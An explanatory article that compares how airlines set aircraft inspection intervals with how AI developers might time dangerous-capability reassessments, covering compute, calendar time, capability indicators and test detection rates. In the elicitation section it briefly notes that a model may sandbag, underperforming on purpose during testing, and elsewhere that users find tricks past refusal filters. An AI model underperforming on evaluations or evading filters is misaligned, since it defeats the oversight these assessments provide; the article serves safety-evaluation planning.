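# Aircraft inspection intervals and the timing of AI reassessment

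## How aircraft inspections and AI reassessments are scheduled

Airlines inspect and service their aircraft on a schedule because metal fatigues, moving parts wear and structure corrodes. Some inspections are due after a set number of flight hours or flight cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing), others after a set number of months, and others when a measurement suggests that a part is deteriorating. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators have been refining how they set these intervals since the 1960s.

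Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar, newer problem. They test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Once they train the model further, or outsiders find better ways to use it, the old result is no longer a good guide. Someone has to decide how much training, time or improvement to allow before a reassessment, which repeats the tests and the accompanying analysis. Aviation has nearly sixty years of organised experience with such decisions, but some of its lessons may not carry over because models don't wear out as aircraft do.

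### One task, from analysis to hangar

The usual method for scheduling inspections of modern airliners is MSG-3 (Maintenance Steering Group 3). Its first ancestor was a decision procedure that an industry task force wrote for the Boeing 747 in 1968. Before that, each airline proposed its own maintenance programme, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Maintenance Review Board Report Maintenance Type Board, and OEM/TCH Inspection Program Procedures* (2010). A second version, in the 1970s, worked upwards from individual components. *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)* (2025), on the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, explains that MSG-3 followed in 1980 and began instead with the consequences of a failure.

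Working groups of specialists go through the aircraft item by item. For each one they ask what it does, how it could fail and whether the crew would notice. They class a failure that could hurt somebody as a safety matter and any other failure as an economic one. They then look for a task that would catch or prevent the failure, which might be an operational check that the emergency locator transmitter works, a functional check of a rudder actuator, a visual inspection or the replacement of a battery. They may also find no task worth doing. Revision 25 of Airbus' *Maintenance Review Board Report* (2022), which covers the A320 family, has two new entries marked "no task selected". MSG-3 allows this because needless maintenance gives mechanics extra chances to make a mistake.

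Task 32.40.00/09 in the same report covers wheels and brakes (40 in the industry's standard numbering), which fall under landing gear (32). In Revision 25, Airbus moved the task from failure effect category 9 to category 8. Both categories are for failures that the crew would not notice in normal operation, but only category 8 failures threaten safety, typically because they leave the aircraft exposed to a second failure. The interval also changed, from 24,000 flight cycles to 72 months or 30,000 flight hours, whichever comes first.

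The effect of this change depends on how the airline uses its aircraft. An A320 that makes five two-hour flights every day would log 1,825 cycles and 3,650 hours a year, so it would have taken about thirteen years to reach the old limit. It now reaches the 72-month limit first, because 30,000 hours would take just over eight years. Mechanics therefore inspect the item more than twice as often.

The Maintenance Review Board, which gives the report its name, formally consists only of regulators. Under the FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards* (2024), the manufacturer produces and owns the report, an industry steering committee accepts it, and the FAA approves it no later than the first delivery of an aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, approved the report for the A320 family.

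The report is still only a minimum. Each airline builds its own programme on it and submits that programme to its own regulator, whose approval applies only to that airline. The airline can adapt a good deal, but FAA policy does not let it delete a task in category 5 or 8, the two safety categories. The wheel-and-brake task's move from category 9 to 8 therefore affected more than its interval, because an airline under FAA rules could no longer argue for dropping the task.

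An airline cannot take an aircraft out of service for every task, so its planners group tasks into checks, which are traditionally named by letter. An A check is light. A C check is much more thorough and is part of base maintenance, which requires large facilities and specialised staff. SKYbrary's *Maintenance Programme* gives the example of a set of basic tasks at 200 flight hours. As a rule of thumb, an A check on current airliners more often comes after several hundred hours, and a C check after roughly eighteen months to two years. Base checks on the Boeing 767 were originally 15 months apart, according to the trade magazine Aircraft Commerce.

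Names such as "A check" and "C check" now come more from habit than from the MSG-3 analysis. Working groups produce only tasks and intervals, and the operator decides how to group them into checks, as AviationPros' *What's This 'A' Check, 'C' Check Stuff?* explains. In 2023 EASA put forward a paper that proposed removing the reference to letter checks from MSG-3.

Bundling tasks into scheduled checks can mean doing some of them earlier than necessary. If an airline runs base checks every 24 months, the wheel-and-brake task, which has a 72-month limit, fits into every third check. If it runs them every 20 months, the fourth check comes at month 80, which is too late, so mechanics must do the task at month 60, a year earlier than the analysis requires. An AI developer who reassesses models only at product releases will likewise have to reassess early whenever the next release would come after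 the deadline.

### Hours, months and condition

The unit used for an inspection interval depends on what causes the damage. SKYbrary's *Aircraft Maintenance* (2025) pairs flight hours with items that run constantly, such as fuel pumps, and flight cycles with items that work once or twice per flight, such as landing gear and brakes. Calendar time suits items that age whether or not the aircraft flies, such as fire extinguishers and structure that can corrode.

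An interval in flight hours or cycles is a usage limit. Until Revision 25, one A320 door task (52.22.00/01) was due every 8,000 flight hours, with no limit in months. It now also has a calendar limit, as many A320 tasks with usage limits do. A task with only a calendar limit is due after the same number of months however much the aircraft flies. For example, the interval for one fuel-system task (28.18.00/12) was 24 months and is now 36. AviationPros notes that private jets fly so little that their maintenance packages are based mainly on calendar time.

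In condition-based inspection, mechanics inspect a part when there are signs of a possible problem. Airlines track the exhaust gas temperature of their engines from flight to flight, and an unexplained rise can lead a mechanic to check inside the engine with a thin camera called a borescope, long before any fixed limit. EASA's list of policy papers on maintenance intervals includes one from as early as 1997 on engine trend monitoring as an alternative to "on-condition" maintenance.

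The term "on condition" is confusing because, in the older usage that SKYbrary records, mechanics inspect the item at fixed periods and use what they find only to decide whether it stays in service. With continuous monitoring, they also use the readings to decide when to take a closer look. Airlines interpreted these terms so differently that MSG-3 stopped classifying maintenance this way and named the task instead. The distinction between scheduling a check and deciding what to do afterward is still useful for AI. A developer who runs an automated test on the first of every month schedules the test by the calendar but uses the result to decide on any follow-up.

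### What a dangerous capability assessment involves

AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks and set their own thresholds, and airlines handled maintenance in roughly the same way before 1968. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) attempts a common description of developers' practice. Because the Forum is an industry body, this is the developers' own account, and much more of it concerns what they may do than what they must do.

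An AI assessment, much like MSG-3, starts from what could go wrong. The developer and outside specialists work out how a model might contribute to severe harm, usually through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous action by the model. The specialists might conclude, for example, that novices trying to make a biological weapon mostly get stuck on laboratory technique. The developer can then test whether the model removes that bottleneck, for instance by asking it virology troubleshooting questions and comparing its answers with experts' answers. If a novice using the model still performs well below expert level, the developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. Analysts then compare the findings with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has said in advance it would not accept without safeguards.

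Automated benchmarks of an AI model take days at most, and they can support the simple argument that a new model scores below an older one the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something surprising turns up. The most realistic method is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success. Frontier Model Forum considers this so expensive that it may make more sense to run one periodically, as a check on the whole field, than to repeat it for every model. Running it periodically would be a calendar interval, though the Forum does not specify its length.

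Much of the labour in assessing a model goes into elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a weapons test even if it can answer the questions, and an attacker may be able to trick it past the refusals or train them away. Developers therefore keep versions with fewer refusals for testing. They also try better prompts, give the model tools and let it reason for longer, and they have to judge how much of this effort a realistic attacker would make. The model may also be underperforming on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Unlike a quick automated check, a full assessment includes expert testing and serious elicitation of this kind.

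Nobody could run full assessments continuously. If training produced a new snapshot of the model each day and an assessment took fourteen days, testing every snapshot would mean running fourteen assessments at once, all needing the same virologists and security experts. Each result would also be for a model two weeks out of date.

A single assessment at the end of training is not enough either, because developers go on fine-tuning and may release a model that differs from the one they tested. Some are trying to assess a snapshot close to the released model and then use automated measurements to confirm that later versions have not changed too much, but the Forum concedes that these techniques are not yet reliable.

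A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer. Users find better prompts and build better tools, often soon after release, and a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with next year's. Somebody may also combine two models whose weaknesses do not overlap. This is the closest AI equivalent to corrosion on a parked aircraft, and it is the best argument for some kind of calendar limit. The Forum suggests that developers treat results as valid for a limited time and schedule reassessment according to how fast techniques are likely to improve. It adds that many developers may also decide in advance what performance gain or period of time will trigger deeper testing.

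A developer needs a way to measure changes to the model itself. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same number of operations. Effective compute adjusts for them, so that equal amounts should give roughly equal capability. For example, suppose a developer trained its last model with 10^25 operations and trains the next with 2 × 10^25, using methods that get three times as much out of each operation. Training compute doubles, but effective compute grows sixfold. The weakness of this measure is that the developer has to estimate the factor of three, whereas an airline reads its flight hours from a record.

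Alternatively, developers can time reassessments by tracking what the model can do. A capability indicator is a cheap, repeatable measurement, such as a benchmark score, that helps a developer decide whether a full assessment is due. Some developers have begun to build dashboards to track these indicators during training. An unusual jump is a reason to investigate further, even though nobody can yet reliably say what a given benchmark gain means for real-world ability.

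### A pairing to test

People often compare AI safety with aviation safety, but generally only in broad terms. The table below makes a more specific comparison, which none of the works cited above proposes. It is inferred from comparing the two practices, so it is a hypothesis to test. One row could also be wrong while another is right. For example, compute might prove a poor guide to danger even if the calendar row is correct.

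| Aircraft interval | Possible AI counterpart | Why look again |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limit: flight hours or flight cycles | Training compute, ideally effective compute | Use wears the part; training changes the model |
| Calendar limit: months or years | Time since the last full assessment | Structure corrodes; outsiders' tools and elicitation improve |
| Monitored condition, such as engine temperature | Capability indicators, such as benchmark scores | A measurement has moved |

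## Choosing what to count: hours, flights, months or compute

The unit for an inspection interval should generally match the cause of the damage: hours for fuel pumps, flights for landing gear and months for corrosion. The top row of that table groups flight hours and flight cycles together, but the choice between them can determine whether an airline's mechanics find a crack in time.

Flights are a better measure than hours for a pressurised fuselage, as they are for landing gear. Air pumped into the cabin stretches the skin as the aircraft climbs, and the skin relaxes as it descends. Repeated stretching starts cracks and lengthens them. Ten one-hour flights stretch the skin ten times, while one ten-hour flight stretches it once.

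Some damage doesn't build up predictably with hours, flights or months. In *Fatigue issues in aircraft maintenance and repairs*, the Boeing engineer Goranson (1997) sorted structural damage by cause. Fatigue builds up with use. Corrosion from a deteriorating protective coating becomes more likely with age, but corrosion from a spill or a leaking seal can start at any time, and dents and scratches are just as random. Engineers can't time an inspection to catch random damage, so they plan inspections of the areas that, in their experience, tend to suffer it.

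Working through an aircraft in this way produces many intervals. Aircraft Commerce counted more than 2,040 tasks in Boeing's maintenance plan for the 777, with six main interval criteria and over 145 different intervals.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper cabin skin tore away. A flight attendant was lost overboard, and eight other people were seriously injured. The captain managed to land on Maui.

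The aircraft had flown 35,496 hours and made 89,680 flights, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a later case study of the accident. Its flights averaged about 24 minutes. In a letter to Aloha, the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1989), noted that Boeing had based its projections of the 737's economic life on about one and a half flights per hour. At that rate, the aircraft would have made roughly 53,000 flights in 35,496 hours, but it had made two-thirds more.

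A rule that the FAA introduced after the accident shows how much the unit matters. It requires airlines to have a programme for assessing repairs to older fuselages by the time a 737 reaches 60,000 flights, according to the copy of the rule on the aviation website RisingUp. At Boeing's assumed rate, an aircraft makes 60,000 flights in 40,000 hours. On the day of the accident, the Aloha aircraft was already almost 30,000 flights past that point, but it would still have been about 4,500 hours short of a 40,000-hour limit.

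Aloha made the same mistake with its D check, the heaviest of the lettered checks, in which mechanics inspect the structure thoroughly. Boeing recommended one every 20,000 hours. Aloha did one every 15,000, which looks stricter, and the FAA approved it. But the NTSB found that Aloha's aircraft were making about three flights an hour:

- Boeing's interval: 20,000 hours × 1.5 flights an hour = 30,000 flights
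- Aloha's interval: 15,000 hours × 3 flights an hour = 45,000 flights

To keep to Boeing's 30,000 flights, Aloha would have needed a D check every 10,000 hours. How far it exceeded that limit depends on the number of flights per hour. The accident aircraft averaged closer to two and a half over its whole life, which gives about 38,000 flights between checks. Short flights also don't always pressurise the cabin fully, so each one may do less damage. The NTSB allowed for this and still found that Aloha's fleet was accumulating pressurisation cycles faster than any other 737 fleet in the world.

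The choice of unit only partly explains the accident. Boeing had glued together the overlapping skin panels of its early 737s and relied on the glue, rather than the rivets, to carry the load. According to the FAA, some of the glue never bonded properly, so moisture got in, corrosion spread and more of the joint separated. The load then shifted to the rivets, where cracks grew with each flight. Months of corrosion therefore made each later flight more damaging. The NTSB thought that Aloha's eight years between complete D checks was too long to catch the corrosion, even though Boeing's plan assumed six to eight years. A limit in flights would have helped, but Aloha also needed a shorter limit in years.

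The inspections were also poor. In November 1987, Aloha's inspectors examined and repaired a similar joint on the other side of the same aircraft. After the accident, investigators found cracks in that joint that must have been 0.09 to 0.13 inches long when it was inspected. The electrical test the inspectors were supposed to use reliably finds cracks over 0.08 inches. Either nobody did the test or somebody did it badly, and counting in a different unit would not have fixed that. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the maintenance programme's failure to detect the damage. It lists Aloha's management, the FAA's oversight and the lack of a permanent repair for the joint among the contributing factors.

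Still, the NTSB (1989) criticised Aloha in a separate letter to the FAA for building its structural programme around flight hours without enough regard for the number of flights. It told Aloha that a maximum number of flights would suit operators with short routes better, and that a calendar cap would suit operators that fly few hours. Similarly, Boeing now recommends that airlines consider a separate maintenance programme for aircraft that fly less than 1,200 hours a year or 100 hours a month.

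Even in the right unit, a limit applies only to the design it was set for. The Los Angeles Times' *United Airlines Flight 811* describes a Boeing 747 with 58,000 hours and 15,000 flights. It had spent over 60% more time in the air than the Aloha 737 but had made only a sixth as many flights. Its 15,000 flights were a quarter of the 737's limit of 60,000, but they had already reached the FAA's limit for the 747.

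### When software needs an interval

Software can need attention at regular intervals even though it doesn't fatigue or corrode. In 2015 the FAA learned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if it stayed switched on for 248 days. A counter inside the generator control units would overflow, and all the units would go into a protective mode at once. The FAA (2015) warned that this could lead to loss of control of the aircraft and required airlines to switch the power off periodically.

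The 248 days probably come from the maximum value of a common type of computer counter, which is 2,147,483,647. A counter that goes up a hundred times a second reaches that value after 248.6 days.

The right unit here is days of continuous power, which none of the usual aircraft counts measure. A 787 left on ground power at a gate for nine months would have the fault without flying, while one that flew every day but was fully powered down each month would not. Three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the repeated task with a requirement to install new software, which removed the cause of the fault and the need for an interval.

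### What the AI counts track

An old assessment of an AI model can become inaccurate because the developer has changed the model or because somebody has found a way to get more out of it. A useful unit has to track at least one of these changes, and somebody has to be able to measure it early enough to act. The candidates differ a good deal on the second requirement. The entries below are inferences from how each quantity arises.

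| Unit | Who can measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | The developer; outsiders can only estimate it | Approximately before training, exactly afterwards |
| Effective compute | The developer, if it has compared its old and new methods | As a forecast before training, better afterwards |
| Inference compute (used in running the model) | Whoever runs the model | During use, though a host can set a cap beforehand |
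| Elapsed time | Anyone | At any point |
| Number of users | The company hosting the model; nobody, if the model is free to download | After release |
| Tools connected to the model | The developer, for its own products; rarely anyone, for tools that outsiders build | At release, and only partly afterwards |

**Raw training compute** no longer looks like the obvious choice. Models trained with more compute tend to be better, and before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute by around 100 times with each full generation of its GPT models. But GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, made its estimates from outside OpenAI and says the exact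 numbers are uncertain.

The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large amount of data. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for example to reason through hard problems. Until recently, developers mostly spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get far more out of post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one that uses the new methods with $20 million and $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

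If the developer of the more expensive model triples its post-training, from $2 million to $6 million, the total rises by only 2%. Epoch AI thinks tripling post-training had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training, which would have raised the total to $602 million. A developer who scheduled reassessments by total compute would therefore record almost no increase even though the model had changed a lot. Aloha had much the same problem with flight hours, which rose slowly while its aircraft accumulated the flights that damaged them. The natural remedy is to count pre-training and post-training separately, as airlines do with hours and flights.

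These figures are rough, because Epoch AI estimated the tenfold saving from limited data and warns that it varies with the benchmark. The distortion may also shrink. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, but thought they could not sustain that rate for much more than a year. Once post-training takes up a large part of the compute budget, tripling it will noticeably raise the total, which is why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

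Over the period that Epoch AI examined, though, raw compute would have been a poor trigger. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Most of the best models of that period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would never have triggered a rule that required a full assessment at four times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from rival companies.

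GPT-4.5 may be another case in which compute was a poor guide to capability. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

The result also depends on which compute is included. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. If earlier experiments are included, the order reverses, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A developer might also use a large model to write training data for a small one, and it isn't clear whether the large model's training should then count towards the small one's total. If a rule specifies only "training compute", the developer decides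 what to include, possibly after seeing which choice makes an assessment due.

**Effective compute** deals with the GPT-5 problem in principle, because it counts better methods as well as raw compute. But how much the methods count depends on the test. Suppose a new model uses half the raw compute of the last one, and its new methods are worth a factor of ten on coding problems but only three on biology questions. Its effective compute is then five times the last model's when measured on coding, but only 1.5 times when measured on biology. If the rule requires a full assessment at four times, one is due by the coding measure but not by the biology measure.

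A developer worried about biological weapons should presumably use the biology factor, but it can only get that factor by measuring how well models do at biology. Effective compute then becomes partly a measure of capability. It also loses some of its advantage for planning, because the developer won't know how well the new methods work at full scale until it has trained the model.

The best argument for keeping compute in the schedule is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Developers have to book virologists and security testers in advance, and a planned run several times larger than the last one is a good reason to do so, much as an airline reserves hangar space from its flight schedule before any inspector has found a crack. A small planned run is much weaker evidence that the testers won't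 be needed, so compute seems better suited to bringing an assessment forward than to justifying skipping one.

**Inference compute**, which a model uses each time it runs, is a poor guide to whether an old assessment result still holds. It may seem the closest match to flight hours, but each flight slightly weakens an aircraft's structure, while running a model doesn't change it once its developer has stopped training it.

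A model allowed to work on a problem for an hour can often do things it can't do in a minute. If the developer tested a model with a small compute budget for each task and later sells it with one ten times larger, the test no longer covers the product, even though the model hasn't changed. It makes more sense to record this budget as a condition of the test than to add it up over time. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may be an exception. Like the 787's control units, it carries state forward until somebody resets it, so the time since the last reset could matter.

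**Elapsed time** is a proxy for everything that people outside the company might have learned since the last assessment. It is a crude proxy because progress comes in bursts. If a developer tested a model in August 2024 and planned to reassess it a year later, the old result would still have been officially valid when the new reasoning methods arrived.

Calendar time has practical advantages. A regulator or a journalist can check a date without access to the company's records. The count also continues when the developer does nothing, which matters for old models that people still use and for models that anyone can download. A model's surroundings can also change a lot within a year. Epoch AI expects the capabilities of the most advanced models to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, partly because open models that run on a personal computer are so close behind. If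 so, someone who wants to combine a company's model with an unrestricted one will have a better unrestricted model to use next year, whatever the company does in the meantime.

**The number of users** affects how soon somebody finds a dangerous way to use a model. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance per month of finding a trick that gets past the model's refusals. With 100,000 users, the chance that at least one finds it in a given month is about 10%. With ten million, it is close to certain. But real users don't search independently, and a few determined experts probably matter more than a million ordinary users. Once someone publishes a trick, everyone can use it. The number of users is therefore a better guide to how much harm a wrong assessment could do than to when the assessment will stop being right. It might justify a more cautious schedule for a popular product, but it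 wouldn't work well as the unit for measuring reassessment intervals.

**The number of tools** is an even weaker measure, because a calculator and the ability to run programs on other people's computers each add one to the count. The need for reassessment depends on which tool was added and what the model can now do with it. A developer also connects each tool on a particular day, so they can first check whether the last assessment covered it.

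## Setting the length of the interval

Once an airline knows whether to count flights, hours or months, someone has to decide how many to allow between inspections. For structure that can crack, engineers start from how long a crack takes to grow from a size inspectors can find to a size that endangers the aircraft. An AI developer can attempt a similar calculation, but its inputs are much less reliable.

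### The growth life of a crack

Under section 25.571 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, the manufacturer of an airliner must show that the aircraft will avoid catastrophic failure from fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects or accidental damage throughout its operational life. Manufacturers mostly do this by making the structure damage-tolerant. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), an advisory circular on how to comply with the rule, defines damage tolerance as the ability of a structure to keep its required strength for a period of use after a given level of damage. Inspectors must find the damage within that period.

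The FAA gives landing gear as an example of a part that doesn't suit this approach. The manufacturer can instead give such a part a safe life, after which the airline must replace it whatever its condition. Engineers test the part under repeated loads and divide how long it lasts by a factor that normally starts at three. A part that survives 90,000 simulated landings might have a safe life of 30,000.

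For damage-tolerant structure, the calculation needs two crack sizes. A second FAA circular, *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2011), explains both. The detectable size is the smallest crack that an average inspector can reliably find in a given spot with given equipment. The critical size is the size at which a crack reduces the structure to the minimum strength the rules require. The part is then still in one piece and should still carry roughly the heaviest load that engineers expect in service. The growth life is the number of flights or hours a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical size. Engineers usually calculate it, though they can sometimes check it by counting the fine lines that a growing crack leaves on a broken surface.

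The interval between inspections is typically a fraction of the growth life. Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical. If mechanics inspect the spot every 12,000 flights, they get one chance to find the crack. If they inspect it every 6,000, they get two, even when the crack becomes detectable just after an inspection. If they find 90% of cracks at each inspection, they miss 10% the first time and a tenth of those the second, so 1% get past both.

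This assumes that the misses are independent, and they may well not be. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider whether an inspector can reach the structure, whether paint or sealant covers it and whether someone has to remove fasteners first. Such obstacles are likely to still be there at the next inspection. If sealant completely hides 5% of cracks and inspectors find almost 95% of the others each time, they still find 90% overall at the first inspection. But the second inspection also misses all the hidden cracks, plus others amounting to about 0.3% of the total, so the airline misses 5.3% of cracks instead of 1%. Inspecting every 4,000 flights would add a third inspection but only lower this to 5.0%, so stripping off the sealant once would help much more.

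The same is true of inspectors. Aloha's inspectors missed cracks that their electrical test should have found, and if they habitually skipped the test, an extra inspection would have achieved little. But a crack is longer by the second inspection, and so easier to see.

Even a 1% miss rate matters in a large fleet. If the same crack develops on 200 aircraft, inspectors will miss two of them on average. The FAA warns that inspections never find every crack, and that each new report makes it more likely that other aircraft are flying with undetected cracks. At some point the agency may require airlines to shorten the interval, or to replace or modify the part on every aircraft.

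The timing of the first inspection is a separate decision, because new structure takes time to start cracking. For small aeroplanes, the FAA typically accepts a first inspection at the age when the chance of a crack reaches 1 in 1,000. It also expects manufacturers to put service experience ahead of their analysis. If airlines are finding cracks at 5,000 hours, the first inspection should come well before then, even if the analysis allows longer.

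### Other failures that give warning

Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines applied similar reasoning to any part that deteriorates visibly before it fails in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), which they wrote for the US Department of Defense. They call the loss of a part's function a "functional failure" and an identifiable sign that it is approaching a "potential failure". Maintenance engineers now call the time between the two the P-F interval. A crack's growth life is one example.

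Nowlan and Heap set three conditions for this kind of inspection. Inspectors must be able to detect that the part has become less resistant to failure. Engineers must be able to define a condition that counts as a potential failure. And the time from that condition to the functional failure must be reasonably consistent, because otherwise engineers can't work out how often to inspect the part.

Engineers choose the point at which deterioration counts as a potential failure. In Nowlan and Heap's example of a fatigue crack, that point comes some time after the crack first becomes visible, but early enough for mechanics to remove the part before it fails. Choosing an earlier point gives more warning, but parts are then thrown away with more life left in them.

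The time left after an inspector finds the problem also matters. The trade website Reliabilityweb, in *RCM on condition task interval determination*, lists as one condition for an inspection that this "net P-F interval" be long enough to be of some use. In the crack example, if mechanics find the crack only at the second look, it may have almost reached the critical size. An airline can accept that because it can ground the aircraft for repair. Someone who has to keep using the equipment until it is repaired needs more time.

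Nor does the interval have to stay the same. Nowlan and Heap reproduce an airline's instructions for inspecting vanes inside the engines of a Boeing 747, where hot gas gradually burns through the metal. Mechanics first look at 600 hours, and what they find determines when they look again:

| Burn-through of the vane | Next inspection |
|---|---|
| Up to ½ × ½ inch | Within 600 hours |
| Up to ¾ × ¾ inch | Within 200 hours |
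| Up to 1 × 1 inch | Within 75 hours |
| Reaching to ⅝ inch from the leading edge | Within 30 hours, once only, to get the aircraft back to base |

Some failures give no warning and go unnoticed when they happen, such as a fault in emergency equipment that nobody has needed. For these, Nowlan and Heap base the inspection interval on how often the equipment fails. In their example, the equipment fails once every 2,000 hours on average. If mechanics check it every 500 hours, it has a 78% chance of lasting until the next check. It is certain to work just after a check and 78% likely to work just before the next, so on average it is available about 89% of the time. Where safety isn't at stake, airlines often aim for 95% availability, which by the same arithmetic would require a check about every 210 hours.

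This last method could suit the safeguards around an AI model. A filter that blocks dangerous requests might stop working when somebody finds a way around it, and the developer might not hear about it. If this happened once a year on average, and the developer fixed the filter whenever a test showed a problem, testing every three months would keep it working about 89% of the time. To reach 95%, the developer would have to test every five or six weeks.

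### From cracks to capabilities

A model's capabilities usually improve from one version to the next, so a developer can hope for some warning. It can set its tests to raise an alert at a capability level some way below the one it considers dangerous. The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer, and the time models take to cross it corresponds to the growth life of a crack.

The following formula adapts the crack calculation to this case. It is an inference from aircraft practice, and none of the developers or regulators mentioned so far has adopted it as a rule.

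interval ≤ (d × D − L) / n

- d is the size of the safety buffer, in doublings of capability
- D is the time that capability takes to double
- L is the time that the developer needs to test the model and build safeguards
- n is the number of looks it wants before it has to act

Capability takes d × D months to cross the buffer. In the worst case, it passes the alert level the day after a test. The developer then has to wait n intervals to get n looks, and after the last look it still needs L months to finish its assessment and get safeguards working. The n intervals and the L months together have to fit into d × D months.

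The best-known measurements of D come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the doubling time longer, at 4.2 months, for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

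Suppose a developer has a buffer of two doublings, so its alert goes off when a model can handle tasks a quarter as long as those that would make it dangerous. The developer needs four months to test the model and build safeguards, and it wants one assessment in the time that remains. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the developer can wait (2 × 4 − 4) / 1 = 4 months between assessments. If it doubles every 89 days, the buffer lasts 178 days. Testing and safeguards take about 122 of those, which leaves 56 days, or just under two months, between assessments.

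The doubling time is about a quarter shorter, but the interval is less than half as long, because the developer needs four months in both cases. The table gives the interval in months for the same buffer under different assumptions.

| Doubling time | L = 4, one look | L = 4, two looks | L = 2, one look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 89 days | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 months | 0 | 0 | 2 |

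An interval of zero means that no testing schedule is frequent enough. Even if the developer tested continuously, it would have at best just enough time to respond after an alert.

Developers have more direct control over preparation time than over the other factors that set the interval. If a developer wants one test in the time available, each month it saves on preparing safeguards can be added to the interval, so building them early may take fewer resources than testing more often. It also needs much less time in reserve if it commits to pausing training and withholding the model until the safeguards are ready, much as an airline grounds an aircraft. This works less well for a model already on sale, because outsiders can keep improving their tools and prompts while the developer builds the safeguards.

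The length of task that a model can handle is only a proxy for a dangerous capability. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can work on a program for twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to somebody making a biological weapon. Scores on many tests of dangerous knowledge also can't keep doubling. A model that goes from 40% to 80% on a set of virology questions can't double its score again. To use the formula for biology, a developer would first need a scale that meaningfully measures how far a model is from being dangerous.

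### When the tests miss something

Requiring a single test is safe only if that test is certain to detect a model that has passed the alert level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) worked out what happens when tests are less reliable in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

They place all dangers on one scale, from 0 to 10, and assume that evaluators can rank their tests by the level of danger that each detects. They also assume that tests never raise a false alarm. The highest level that any test detects is therefore a minimum for how dangerous the AI is, and the true level may be higher. How likely the tests are to pick up a danger at a given point on the scale depends on a detection rate, k. If k is the same everywhere, and AI has gone x units past a threshold, the chance that the tests have still not picked up the crossing is:

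chance of missing it = e^(−k × x)

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and let AI advance by one unit per time step. They compare good tests with weak ones, giving the good tests four times the detection rate. On average, evaluators notice that AI has crossed the threshold half a step late with good tests and 1.5 steps late with weak ones. These averages exclude the cases in which evaluators never notice, which happens just under 10% of the time with the weak tests.

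Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results, so we can apply them to a safety buffer. If we treat the threshold as the alert level and the buffer is two units wide, AI has about a 2% chance of crossing the whole buffer unnoticed with the good tests, and a 37% chance with the weak tests.

Bova and colleagues next suppose that evaluators can run only a few tests for the more severe dangers, so the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of never noticing the crossing rises to about 10% with the good tests and 40% with the weak ones. But the average delay with the weak tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because evaluators now never notice many of the crossings they would have noticed late, and these don't count towards the average. A developer that judged its schedule by how late its past alerts came could easily be misled in the same way.

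Evaluators can also miss the crossing, or notice it late, if they concentrate their tests at the wrong levels. If the threshold lies above the point where testing thins out, they miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, even with the good tests. If they test heavily above level 6 and neglect everything below it, they notice the crossing about one step later than they would with even coverage, and they get little warning that AI is approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to what AI can currently do and tests for more severe dangers.

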